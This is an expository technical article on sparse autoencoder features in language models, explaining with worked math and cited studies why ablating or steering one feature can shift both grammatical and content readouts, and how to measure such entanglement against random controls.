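# Sparse autoencoder features that affect several outputs at once, and the limits they set on causal claims

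## Sparse autoencoders, readouts and interventions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with a number for its strength on a given text, is called a feature, and the whole set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Many features seem to have a plain meaning. For example, one is active on Arabic script and another on plural nouns. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, look for such features and change them inside the running model to learn what they do.

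In an invented but typical case, a language model has processed the words "The teachers" and gives "are" a much higher probability than "is" as the next word. A researcher has found a feature that is active on plural nouns in thousands of sentences, and sets it to zero while the model runs. The model now continues with "is", as the researcher expected, but the topic of the continuation also changes from a pay dispute at a school to a film.

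The name "plural feature" fits the change in the verb but doesn't explain the change in topic. The feature may carry information about both, the topic may have changed only because the verb did, or removing any feature of that size might have had the same effect.

### The residual stream and the SAE

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer takes in that vector and adds its own result to it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between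 logits.

An SAE works on the activation vector at one place in the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAE has two steps. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

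Here $u_i$ is a learned direction, $a_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of $x$ from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training looks for the directions and offsets that minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|v_i\|$$

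The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises every unit of activation, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so training favours describing a vector with few features. Without the factor $\|v_i\|$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features. In all three of their SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

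A feature therefore has two vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder vector $u_i$ as reading from the residual stream and the decoder vector $v_i$ as writing into it. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector determines what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is. The unembedding converts that addition into higher logits for the tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way. Either vector can have a clear interpretation even if the other does not.

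### Superposition and the hope of one meaning per feature

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example. Two properties of the input, each present with a small probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first is present,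 and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, because $h$ is then zero and looks like the absence of both. Sharing therefore causes few errors when the properties are rare. Its drawback is interference: a measurement along one direction also picks up whatever is active on overlapping directions.

If a model stores its concepts in this way, the meaningful units are directions, and a sparse dictionary might recover them one by one. In an encouraging early result, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. However, the model had only one layer, and in such a model features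 act on the logits almost linearly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a broader test, in which the researchers removed features one at a time and measured how widely the changes spread over the output logits. The effective spread was 10–14% of all the logits, against about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. Removing a feature was therefore more precise, but a tenth of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is still thousands of tokens, so one feature could affect both a verb form and a topic.

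The training objective of a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. It has no term for a feature's effect on the model's output, so a feature can satisfy the objective while its decoder direction affects several outputs. Bricken and colleagues described the absence of such a term as an advantage, because downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on an interpretation.

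### Readouts

A study of several outputs has to represent each kind of output with a readout, which is a number computed from the model. Grammatical readouts measure form, such as the choice between "are" and "is", while content readouts measure meaning, such as topic, sentiment or the answer to a question about the text.

The most common grammatical readout is a logit difference. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For such a pair their measure is

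$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction, so $m(x)$ equals the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A value of 2 means that "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is", and a value of −1 means that "is" is about 2.7 times as probable as "are". An intervention that changes $m(x)$ from 2 to −1 moves the readout by −3. The same method works for content, for example with a pair of words that express opposite sentiments.

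The other common readout comes from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property off the model's activations. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense on the middle layer of two multilingual models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They summed the activation vectors over the tokens of a sentence and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The readout is the regression's score before its conversion into a probability:

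$$s = q \cdot \sum_t x_t + r$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $r$ are the probe's learned weights and offset. A high score on a "plural" probe shows that a linear classifier can recover plurality from the activations. Whether the model itself uses that information when it picks a verb is a separate matter.

Two readouts show co-movement when a single intervention on a feature or set of features shifts both. In the teachers example, the intervention shifted both the logit difference between "are" and "is" and some measure of topic.

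### Ablation, steering and the reconstruction error

Both standard interventions change a feature's activation and let the model run on. Ablation sets the activation to zero. Steering sets it to a chosen value, usually a high one. The complication is that the SAE never reproduces the activation exactly. Marks and colleagues write the original vector as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Suppose that a researcher encodes $x$, sets feature $i$ to zero, decodes, and gives the model the result. The model then receives

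$$\hat{x} - f_i(x)\, v_i = x - f_i(x)\, v_i - \varepsilon(x)$$

This is two edits at once: the removal of the feature, and the removal of everything the SAE failed to capture. The remedy is to add the error back. With $c$ as the new value of the feature, the corrected intervention is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, v_i$$

Ablation sets $c$ to zero, which gives $x' = x - f_i(x)\, v_i$. Steering sets $c$ to a chosen value. Some studies use mean-ablation, which sets $c$ to the feature's average activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same correction to a vision model and multiplies the activation by a factor $\gamma$, so the edit becomes $(\gamma - 1) f_i(x)\, v_i$. Unlike steering to a fixed value, this scaling cannot activate an inactive feature.

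Correcting for SAE error matters a great deal for any claim about two readouts. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into a linear and a nonlinear part and finds that both contribute to the model's loss of accuracy, roughly in proportion to their size. An uncorrected ablation could therefore disturb grammar and content together even where the feature was inactive, and the joint change would be an artefact of the SAE.

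Published methods differ in how they handle the reconstruction error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a steering formula that passes the decoded vector to the model without the error, and compares the result with the unmodified model, so the measured effect includes the effect of omitting the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one feature. The error is then absent from both sides, so the effect of omitting it can't be mistaken for the feature's effect, but both measurements are of a degraded model.

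When the error is added back, ablating features leaves $\varepsilon(x)$ unchanged, and $\varepsilon(x)$ may contain information about number. A small effect may therefore understate how much the model relies on number. In the agreement tasks, Marks and colleagues could still eliminate the model's performance by ablating only a few features, with every error term left in place.

The formula also shows why a probe score and a logit difference are different kinds of evidence. If a linear probe takes as input the same vectors that the researcher edits, ablating feature $i$ at every token changes the score by exactly $-\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(q \cdot v_i)$. The model's later layers do not affect this change. Brinkmann and colleagues placed their SAEs and probes at the same layer, so a fall in probe accuracy after ablation shows that the probe depended on the ablated features. A logit difference at the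 output can change only if the rest of the model responds to the edit.

### Activation, effect and exclusivity

A claim about a feature concerns what activates it, what changing it does, or whether changing it does anything else. A label such as "plural feature" tends to conflate these three claims.

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and describing what they share. The label describes what activates the feature, but it can mislead badly about the feature's effect on the output. Arad and colleagues gave features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's associated tokens match the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes its associated tokens. Few features scored high on both. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score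 of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced fluent sentences about hair. Features like the first dominated the early layers, and features like the second dominated the late ones.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, without further assumptions about the model, no correlation between a feature and a behaviour can determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect once the edit leaves the observed range. With ordinary text, we can observe the output only at the activations that the text produces. Let $F$ be the model's output as a function of the activation $x$, let $x_1$ be any observed activation, and let $\zeta$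 be a direction perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Adding $\zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$ to $F$ leaves the output at every observed activation unchanged, but changes the effect of an intervention with average edit $\bar{u}$ by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. If the edit leaves the observed range, meaning that $\bar{u}$ lies outside the span of those differences, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make this change any number.

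Access to the model's weights makes it possible to predict the effect of an ablation more accurately than observations alone allow. For ablations of single features that had some effect, Guo and colleagues predicted the direction of the change from the model's gradients and were right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance. Many of the misses probably occurred because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active elsewhere. In one example, which they chose after the fact, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked highest on observational evidence barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

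A well-controlled intervention can show that a feature affects one output without showing that it affects only that output. Liu and Deng ablated features whose decoder vectors pointed clearly at one group of tokens, and compared each with a control feature of matched norm that was active at the same position. The logit of the associated token changed more for the chosen feature in 88–100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8–7.1, against 0.02–0.13 for the controls. This is strong evidence that the features have the effects their weights suggest. But the test measures only one token per feature, so it would not detect a large side effect on another output. The scale of evidence proposed by Shi and colleagues has a similar gap. Its level for causal use requires an intervention to change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and a feature could meet that standard for both number and topic at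 the same time.

To show that a feature affects only its target, a researcher needs at least one other readout that the feature should not affect, and a measure of selectivity, which compares the effect on the target with the effects elsewhere. In the teachers example, the topic was such a readout, and ablating the feature changed it as well as turning "are" into "is". The researcher can report both effects for this prompt and say that the feature is active on plural nouns. To call it a feature for grammatical number and nothing else, the researcher would have to show that the topic changed only because the verb did.

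## Why one feature can move two readouts

In the teachers example, one edit changed both the verb and the topic. A short calculation predicts the size of each change and shows when one of them would be zero.

### The first-order rule

Let $m$ be any readout, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is". Its gradient $\nabla m(x)$ is a vector that lists how fast the readout changes with each coordinate of the activation $x$, with the effects of all later layers included. For a small edit $\delta$,

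$$m(x + \delta) - m(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

Ablation and steering both add $\delta = (c - f_i(x))\,v_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is its new value and $v_i$ is its decoder direction. The readout therefore changes by

$$\Delta m \approx \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,\big(v_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\big)$$

To first order, editing a feature changes a readout by the change in the feature's activation times the dot product of the feature's direction with the readout's gradient. The change in activation is the same for every readout, so in this approximation any difference between the edit's effects on two readouts comes from the dot products.

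Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The grammatical readout has the gradient (1, 0) and the content readout has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). A feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) is active at 5, so ablation changes its activation by −5:

$$\Delta m_{\text{grammar}} = -5\,(0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0) = -4$$

$$\Delta m_{\text{content}} = -5\,(0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8) = -4.8$$

A researcher who measured only the verb would probably call this a grammar feature, although it has a larger effect on content. A feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) and the same activation would also change grammar by −4, but its effect on content would be −5 (0.48 − 0.48) = 0.

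A feature moves both readouts unless its direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to one of their gradients. There are many such directions, since those orthogonal to a given gradient fill a subspace of $d - 1$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions. But SAE training does not select for them, because its objective contains no gradient of any readout. Even the direction (1, 0), which points straight along the grammar gradient, moves grammar by −5 and content by −3, because the two gradients are not orthogonal to each other.

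The rule is exact for a linear probe on the edited activations because the probe's gradient is the same everywhere. It is an approximation for readouts at the model's output. Researchers call this approximation attribution patching when they use it to rank many components at once. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for SAE features in most of Pythia-70M. It underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they replaced the single gradient with gradients from ten points between the original and the edited activation.

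### How far a random direction moves a readout

Two directions are almost never exactly orthogonal by chance, so nearly every feature moves both readouts a little. To judge a measured effect, we need to know how large an effect an arbitrary direction would have.

If a random direction and the gradient both have length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, their dot product is the direction's first coordinate. The squares of the direction's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The typical size of the dot product is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions that is about 0.7, which is why the small example makes overlap look inevitable. In a model with 2,500 dimensions it is 0.02. Ablating a random direction with an activation of 5 in that model would move each readout by about 0.1, compared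 with 4 and 4.8 in the example.

A dot product of 0.8 would be 40 times the typical size, so a feature that moves both readouts strongly does not do so by accident. Consistent with this, removing the control features in Liu and Deng's ablations barely changed the logits. However, real features point in directions along which the model's activations vary, not in uniformly random ones, and readouts probably depend on those directions more than on others. It is therefore fairer to compare a feature with others from the same dictionary. A feature is entangled if intervening on it moves two or more readouts by more than intervening on matched random features does.

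### Form and meaning in the same words

Many words express form and meaning at once. In "The shop closed at noon", the verb ending marks the past tense and also places the event in the past. A language model needs this information to choose "was" over "is" in the next sentence, and to answer whether the shop is still open. If the model stores past tense along one direction, the gradients of both readouts have a component along it. Even an SAE that recovered this direction perfectly would produce a feature that moves both readouts. A better dictionary would not separate them, because the same verb ending carries both the form and the meaning. A later section covers German articles, a denser case.

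A model may also compute content from grammar. In "the manager of the singers who were late", only the verb shows that the singers were late, so a model has to use the verb's number to answer "Who was late?" Grammar can also depend on content. "Sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so after "The sheep by the gate", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the earlier text described one animal or a flock.

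The chain rule shows what such a dependence does to the gradients. If the content readout depends on the grammatical readout with sensitivity $k$, and on other information $r$, then

$$\nabla m_{\text{content}} = k\,\nabla m_{\text{grammar}} + \nabla r$$

Any feature that changes grammar now changes content by $k$ times as much, plus any effect it has through $r$. The gradients in the example fit this pattern, since (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (1, 0) plus (0, 0.8). On this reading, the apparently selective direction (0.8, −0.6) changes content by −2.4 through grammar and by +2.4 through the other information. These effects cancel, so a feature can alter the information a readout depends on without changing the readout.

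Overlapping gradients look the same whether the model stores two properties together or computes one from the other. A later section describes the further tests needed to tell these cases apart.

### Features that merge concepts

An SAE sometimes merges two concepts that the model represents on separate directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when a dictionary is too small for the concepts in the data and those concepts tend to occur together. In their simplest experiment, an SAE with a single feature had to reconstruct two concepts on orthogonal directions. Concept A appeared in 25% of inputs, and concept B appeared in a fifth of those inputs and in no others. The feature should have learned only A's direction, but the direction it learned also had a component along B, about a quarter as large as its component along A.

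A small calculation reproduces this ratio. Let the feature's direction make an angle $\theta$ with A's, tilted towards B's, and let the SAE reconstruct each input by projecting it onto that direction. Inputs with A alone (20% of the total) then have a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$, and inputs with both concepts (5%) have a squared error of $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is

$$L(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

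Near $\theta = 0$, a small tilt adds very little error on the inputs with A alone, because $\sin^2\theta$ is flat there, while the error on the other inputs starts falling immediately. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees. The component of B is then 0.24 times that of A.

Recipes are a plausible example in language. Nearly all of them contain imperatives such as "stir" and "add", but imperatives also occur in many other texts. A small dictionary with a feature for imperatives and none for recipes could reconstruct activations better by mixing some cooking into the imperative feature. Ablating that feature would then change the verb form and also move the text away from food.

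A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing in this experiment. It removed the mixing only when B could also appear without A. When B was less likely to appear with A than without it, the feature absorbed a negative component of B, so ablating it would strengthen B in the output.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training with and without them, and checked whether the old decoder directions had lost components along the new ones. They subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, a feature for the HTML attribute "rel" lost part of its direction when the dictionary gained a feature for style sheets, which web pages link to with that attribute.

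Larger dictionaries have a different problem, called absorption. Suppose a word needs two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for "plural" and one for "children". With two separate features, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.4\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "children" feature that includes plurality, together with a "plural" feature that is inactive on "children". Ablating the "plural" feature would not change the verb after "children", but ablating the "children" feature would change both the verb and the topic.

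In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with spelling. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the main S feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Another feature is active on "short" and its variants. The second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as the main feature's usually is. The product of activation and dot product is therefore similar for the two features, so the first-order rule predicts similar effects.

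The ablation results matched this prediction. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they removed the component along the probe from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that a feature for a word's meaning also supplied information about its spelling, through its component along the probe. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity.

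Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one kind of merging but increases another. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries show more hedging. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight improved most benchmark scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

Large dictionaries can also combine independent concepts. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can describe any coloured shape with two of six features, or with one of nine, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into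 parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these lists are incomplete, but they show that single features can combine spelling and meaning.

### Fan-out through later layers

A feature can also move two readouts when its direction encodes neither of them, because every later layer takes the edited vector as input. This can happen through attention. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information the head copies from the second position to the first. Suppose a feature on "teachers" makes the key at that position a better match for later queries. Ablating the feature would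 reduce how much the head copies from there, so less information about both number and schools would reach the verb.

Liu and Deng tested whether features affect attention in this way. They used the weights alone to pick features whose directions should strongly influence the next layer's queries or keys, then ablated those features. In the median pair, the selected feature changed its head's attention more than a control of matched norm did, by a factor of 43 to 2,161 for queries and 9 to 37 for keys, depending on the layer and the model. Such features may be common. By the study's criterion, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B were query specialists, although these shares depend heavily on the threshold. Liu and Deng measured attention but did not test whether the effects reached both a grammatical and a content readout.

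In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found two pathways for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". In one, features that detect the number of the subject directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A boundary feature on this second pathway affects agreement even though its activations indicate clause structure. The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. By layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has already moved information about a word's first letter to the final position, so edits at the word itself in later layers have little effect.

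Normalisation affects all readouts at once. Before a layer uses the residual stream, the model rescales the whole vector to a standard length. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), a feature contributes the 3, and a content readout depends only on the second coordinate. Scaled to length 1, the vector is (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the feature gives (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling. The content readout rises from 0.8 to 1, although the ablation itself changed only the first coordinate. If the model slightly favoured "school" over "film" before the edit, it now favours "school" more strongly. A single feature is usually a small part of a vector with thousands of dimensions, so this effect should be modest unless the feature is unusually strong.

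### Edits that damage the output

Steering can push an activation so far that the first-order rule no longer applies. With $a = c - f_i(x)$ for the change in activation, the next term in the expansion gives

$$\Delta m \approx a\,(v_i \cdot \nabla m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,(v_i^{\top} H\, v_i)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives. Take the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has no first-order effect on content, and let $v_i^{\top} H v_i$ be 0.04 for content and zero for grammar. Ablation from an activation of 5 moves grammar by −4 and content by 0.5. Steering that raises the activation by 20 moves grammar by 16 and content by 8. The effect on content has grown from an eighth of the effect on grammar to a half, so the same feature looks much less selective under the stronger edit.

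Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose dividing the size of the second term by that of the first to flag unreliable estimates. For a single feature this ratio is

$$\frac{|a|\;|v_i^{\top} H\, v_i|}{2\,|v_i \cdot \nabla m|}$$

The relative error of the first-order rule grows with the strength of the edit and becomes very large when the dot product is close to zero, so the rule is least reliable for readouts that a feature seems not to affect. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the edit. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component does not show where the estimate will fail. In GPT-2, four components account for 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

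Attention can change abruptly under a strong edit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score behind it has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. Replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt did not produce changes of this size, but directions trained to alter the output could. Strongly steering an SAE feature might also produce them, and the attention head would then copy information from positions it normally ignores.

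When a feature is steered too strongly, the model stops producing normal text. Arad and colleagues saw this with their hair feature, which made the model write the word "hair" over and over. Verb agreement and topic both break down in such text, as would most other readouts, but this is weak evidence of what the feature represents. To avoid such text, they chose the steering strength that gave the best ratio of concept words to perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is to a language model.

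### What a feature reads and what it writes

A feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, but only the decoder vector appears in the dot products of the first-order rule. Whether the two readouts move together therefore depends on what the feature adds to the model's activations, while its label usually describes the inputs that activate it.

Liu and Deng measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the encoder and decoder vectors in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B. Even at 0.8, a feature can have a side effect that its activations don't reveal. For example, an encoder direction of (1, 0) has a similarity of exactly 0.8 with the worked example's decoder direction, (0.8, 0.6). Such a feature would respond only to the first coordinate, so its activations would suggest pure grammar, yet ablating it would change content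 by −4.8. Absorption produces the same kind of mismatch, since the "short" feature responds to one word but writes its first letter as well. Hedging mixes the second concept into both vectors about equally, so the texts that activate the feature should also show traces of that concept.

The contrast between early and late layers that Arad and colleagues found also appears in the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that encoder vectors in early layers often match a coherent group of input tokens, while decoder vectors in late layers often match a coherent group of output tokens. Ablation can test only claims about what a feature writes through its decoder vector, not whether a label correctly describes when the feature is active.

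Arad and colleagues' input and output scores measure only part of what a feature does. Both depend on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most, and the output score comes from steering on a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". In the middle layers of Gemma 2, most features scored low on both. These features may contribute to intermediate computation that neither score measures, and a low output score does not rule out effects on other tokens.

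Features that scored high on both often promoted words that tend to follow the words they respond to. One feature in layer 3 is associated with "have", "has" and "had". Steering it produced "I believe the answer been found so far", as though the model had just processed a form of "have". The steering changed the form of the next verb, which would surprise a researcher who expected it to promote "have". Steering another feature, associated with "contact", filled the text with "lenses".

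The distinction matters for steering. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, which scores how well steered text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Removing features with low output scores raised their average from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

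Ablation and steering also test a feature in different contexts. Ablation has an effect only where the feature is active, so it shows what the feature contributes in its usual contexts. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction on any prompt, including prompts where the feature would be inactive. An effect on both readouts that appears only under steering may therefore never occur when the model runs normally.

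## How to measure whether two readouts move together

To test whether a feature moves two readouts, a researcher can ablate it in many contexts, measure both readouts each time, and compare the results with those from ablating random features. The main difficulties are making the two effects comparable and ruling out other explanations.

### Choosing and checking the readouts

Suppose the researcher in the teachers example wants to test several hundred features. The logit difference between "are" and "is" can serve as the grammatical readout. For content, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish text about schools from text about films. The probe should read a layer after the one where the researcher edits the features, so that its score depends on how the model responds to the edit.

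Both readouts have to work on the unmodified model. The logit difference should be positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones, and the researcher should discard contexts in which the model gets the verb wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar filter in *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, verbs and other entities. They kept the entities and prompts on which the language model Llama-2-7B was most accurate, which gave an average accuracy of 94–97%.

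A probe should also be tested on words absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which country a city is in. The probes were always right on new prompts about cities in the training data, but only 78% of the time on new cities. Probes for the language spoken in a city were 60% accurate on new cities. A topic probe could similarly learn to recognise "pupil" and "classroom" but fail on other text about schools.

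The direction of a probe can depend on arbitrary training choices. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to separate true statements from false ones, with different penalties on large weights. Every probe reached at least 98% accuracy on its training data, but the most important features varied with the penalty. They compared the top 30 features of each penalised probe with those of the unpenalised one. Of the features on either list, 62% were on both with the weakest penalty, but only 7% were with the strongest. Two similarly accurate probes can therefore respond to different ablations, so it is worth repeating the measurement with a second probe.

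### Putting both effects on one scale

A logit difference and a probe score have different units. Dividing each effect by the readout's baseline spread makes them comparable. Let $x$ be the activation in some context, $x'$ the activation after the ablation, and $s_m$ the standard deviation of readout $m$ over all the contexts in the unmodified model. The standardised effect is

$$e_m = \frac{m(x') - m(x)}{s_m}$$

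An effect of −1 means the ablation lowered the readout by about as much as it typically differs from its average in ordinary text.

In an invented example, a logit difference measures grammar and has a standard deviation of 2.5, and a topic score measures content and has a standard deviation of 40. Ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by 3 and the topic score by 4. Dividing each change by its readout's standard deviation gives standardised effects of −1.2 for grammar and −0.1 for content, so the effect on grammar is larger even though the raw change in the topic score is slightly bigger.

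Two readouts measured in logits may also differ in how easily they move. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that each respond to a single word. This lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.22 for function words, such as "the" or "of", and 0.06 for content nouns. A readout built from "are" and "is" may therefore move more than one built from two nouns, even if the features behind them are equally important to the model.

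The baseline spread depends on the choice of contexts. If half are about schools and half about films, the topic score varies a lot and every effect on content looks small. Guo and colleagues standardised their readout within each task and compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. Without that restriction, differences in task, answer and length would have accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient. Researchers should fix the contexts before measuring any effects and report the spread along with the results.

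### Ablating features and random controls

The researcher then ablates each feature in a few hundred contexts where it is active, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and records both standardised effects for each context. This requires many model runs, and a later section covers attempts to predict side effects without them.

The researcher should compare these effects with those of random features, not with zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablating nine selected features reduced the model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. When random sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly were ablated instead, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 trials, so about 6 points of the original drop could have come from ablating any nine such features.

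Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features as in the target set is a weak control. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a randomly chosen feature is usually inactive on a given token, so ablating it does nothing. Choosing random features that match the target features in activation frequency and strength avoids this. For sets of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a stricter method, which adds random features until ablating them removes a vector from the residual stream about as long as the one removed by ablating the target set, though this may take more features than the target set contains.

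### A worked example

The effects in this table are invented. Each is an average over many contexts, in units of baseline spread.

| Feature | Effect on grammar | Effect on content | Share on grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.1 | 92% |
| B | −0.9 | −0.8 | 53% |
| C | 0.05 | −1.1 | 4% |

The last column is the size of the effect on grammar divided by the summed sizes of both effects. For feature B, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

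Suppose 95% of the matched random features move each readout by less than 0.2. By this standard, A moves only grammar, C moves only content, and B moves both, so B is an entangled feature.

A researcher who measured only the verb would rank A and B at the top and might ablate them together as "the grammar features". If their effects add up, ablating both changes grammar by −2.1 and content by −0.9. The set was chosen only for grammar, yet it changes content almost as much as C does. Leaving B out would reduce the effect on content by 89% and the effect on grammar by 43%. The effects may not add up, so the researcher should also ablate the two features together and measure the result.

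The share has two weaknesses. It means little when both effects are small. For example, effects of 0.02 and 0.01 give a share of 67%, even though neither differs from a random feature's effect. The share also depends on the baseline spread. If the contexts covered more topics and the content readout's spread doubled, B's effect on content would halve to −0.4 and its share on grammar would rise to 69%, with no change in the feature or the model. It is therefore best to report both effects as well as the share. A later section describes the selectivity and independence formulas that Mueller and colleagues use for steering.

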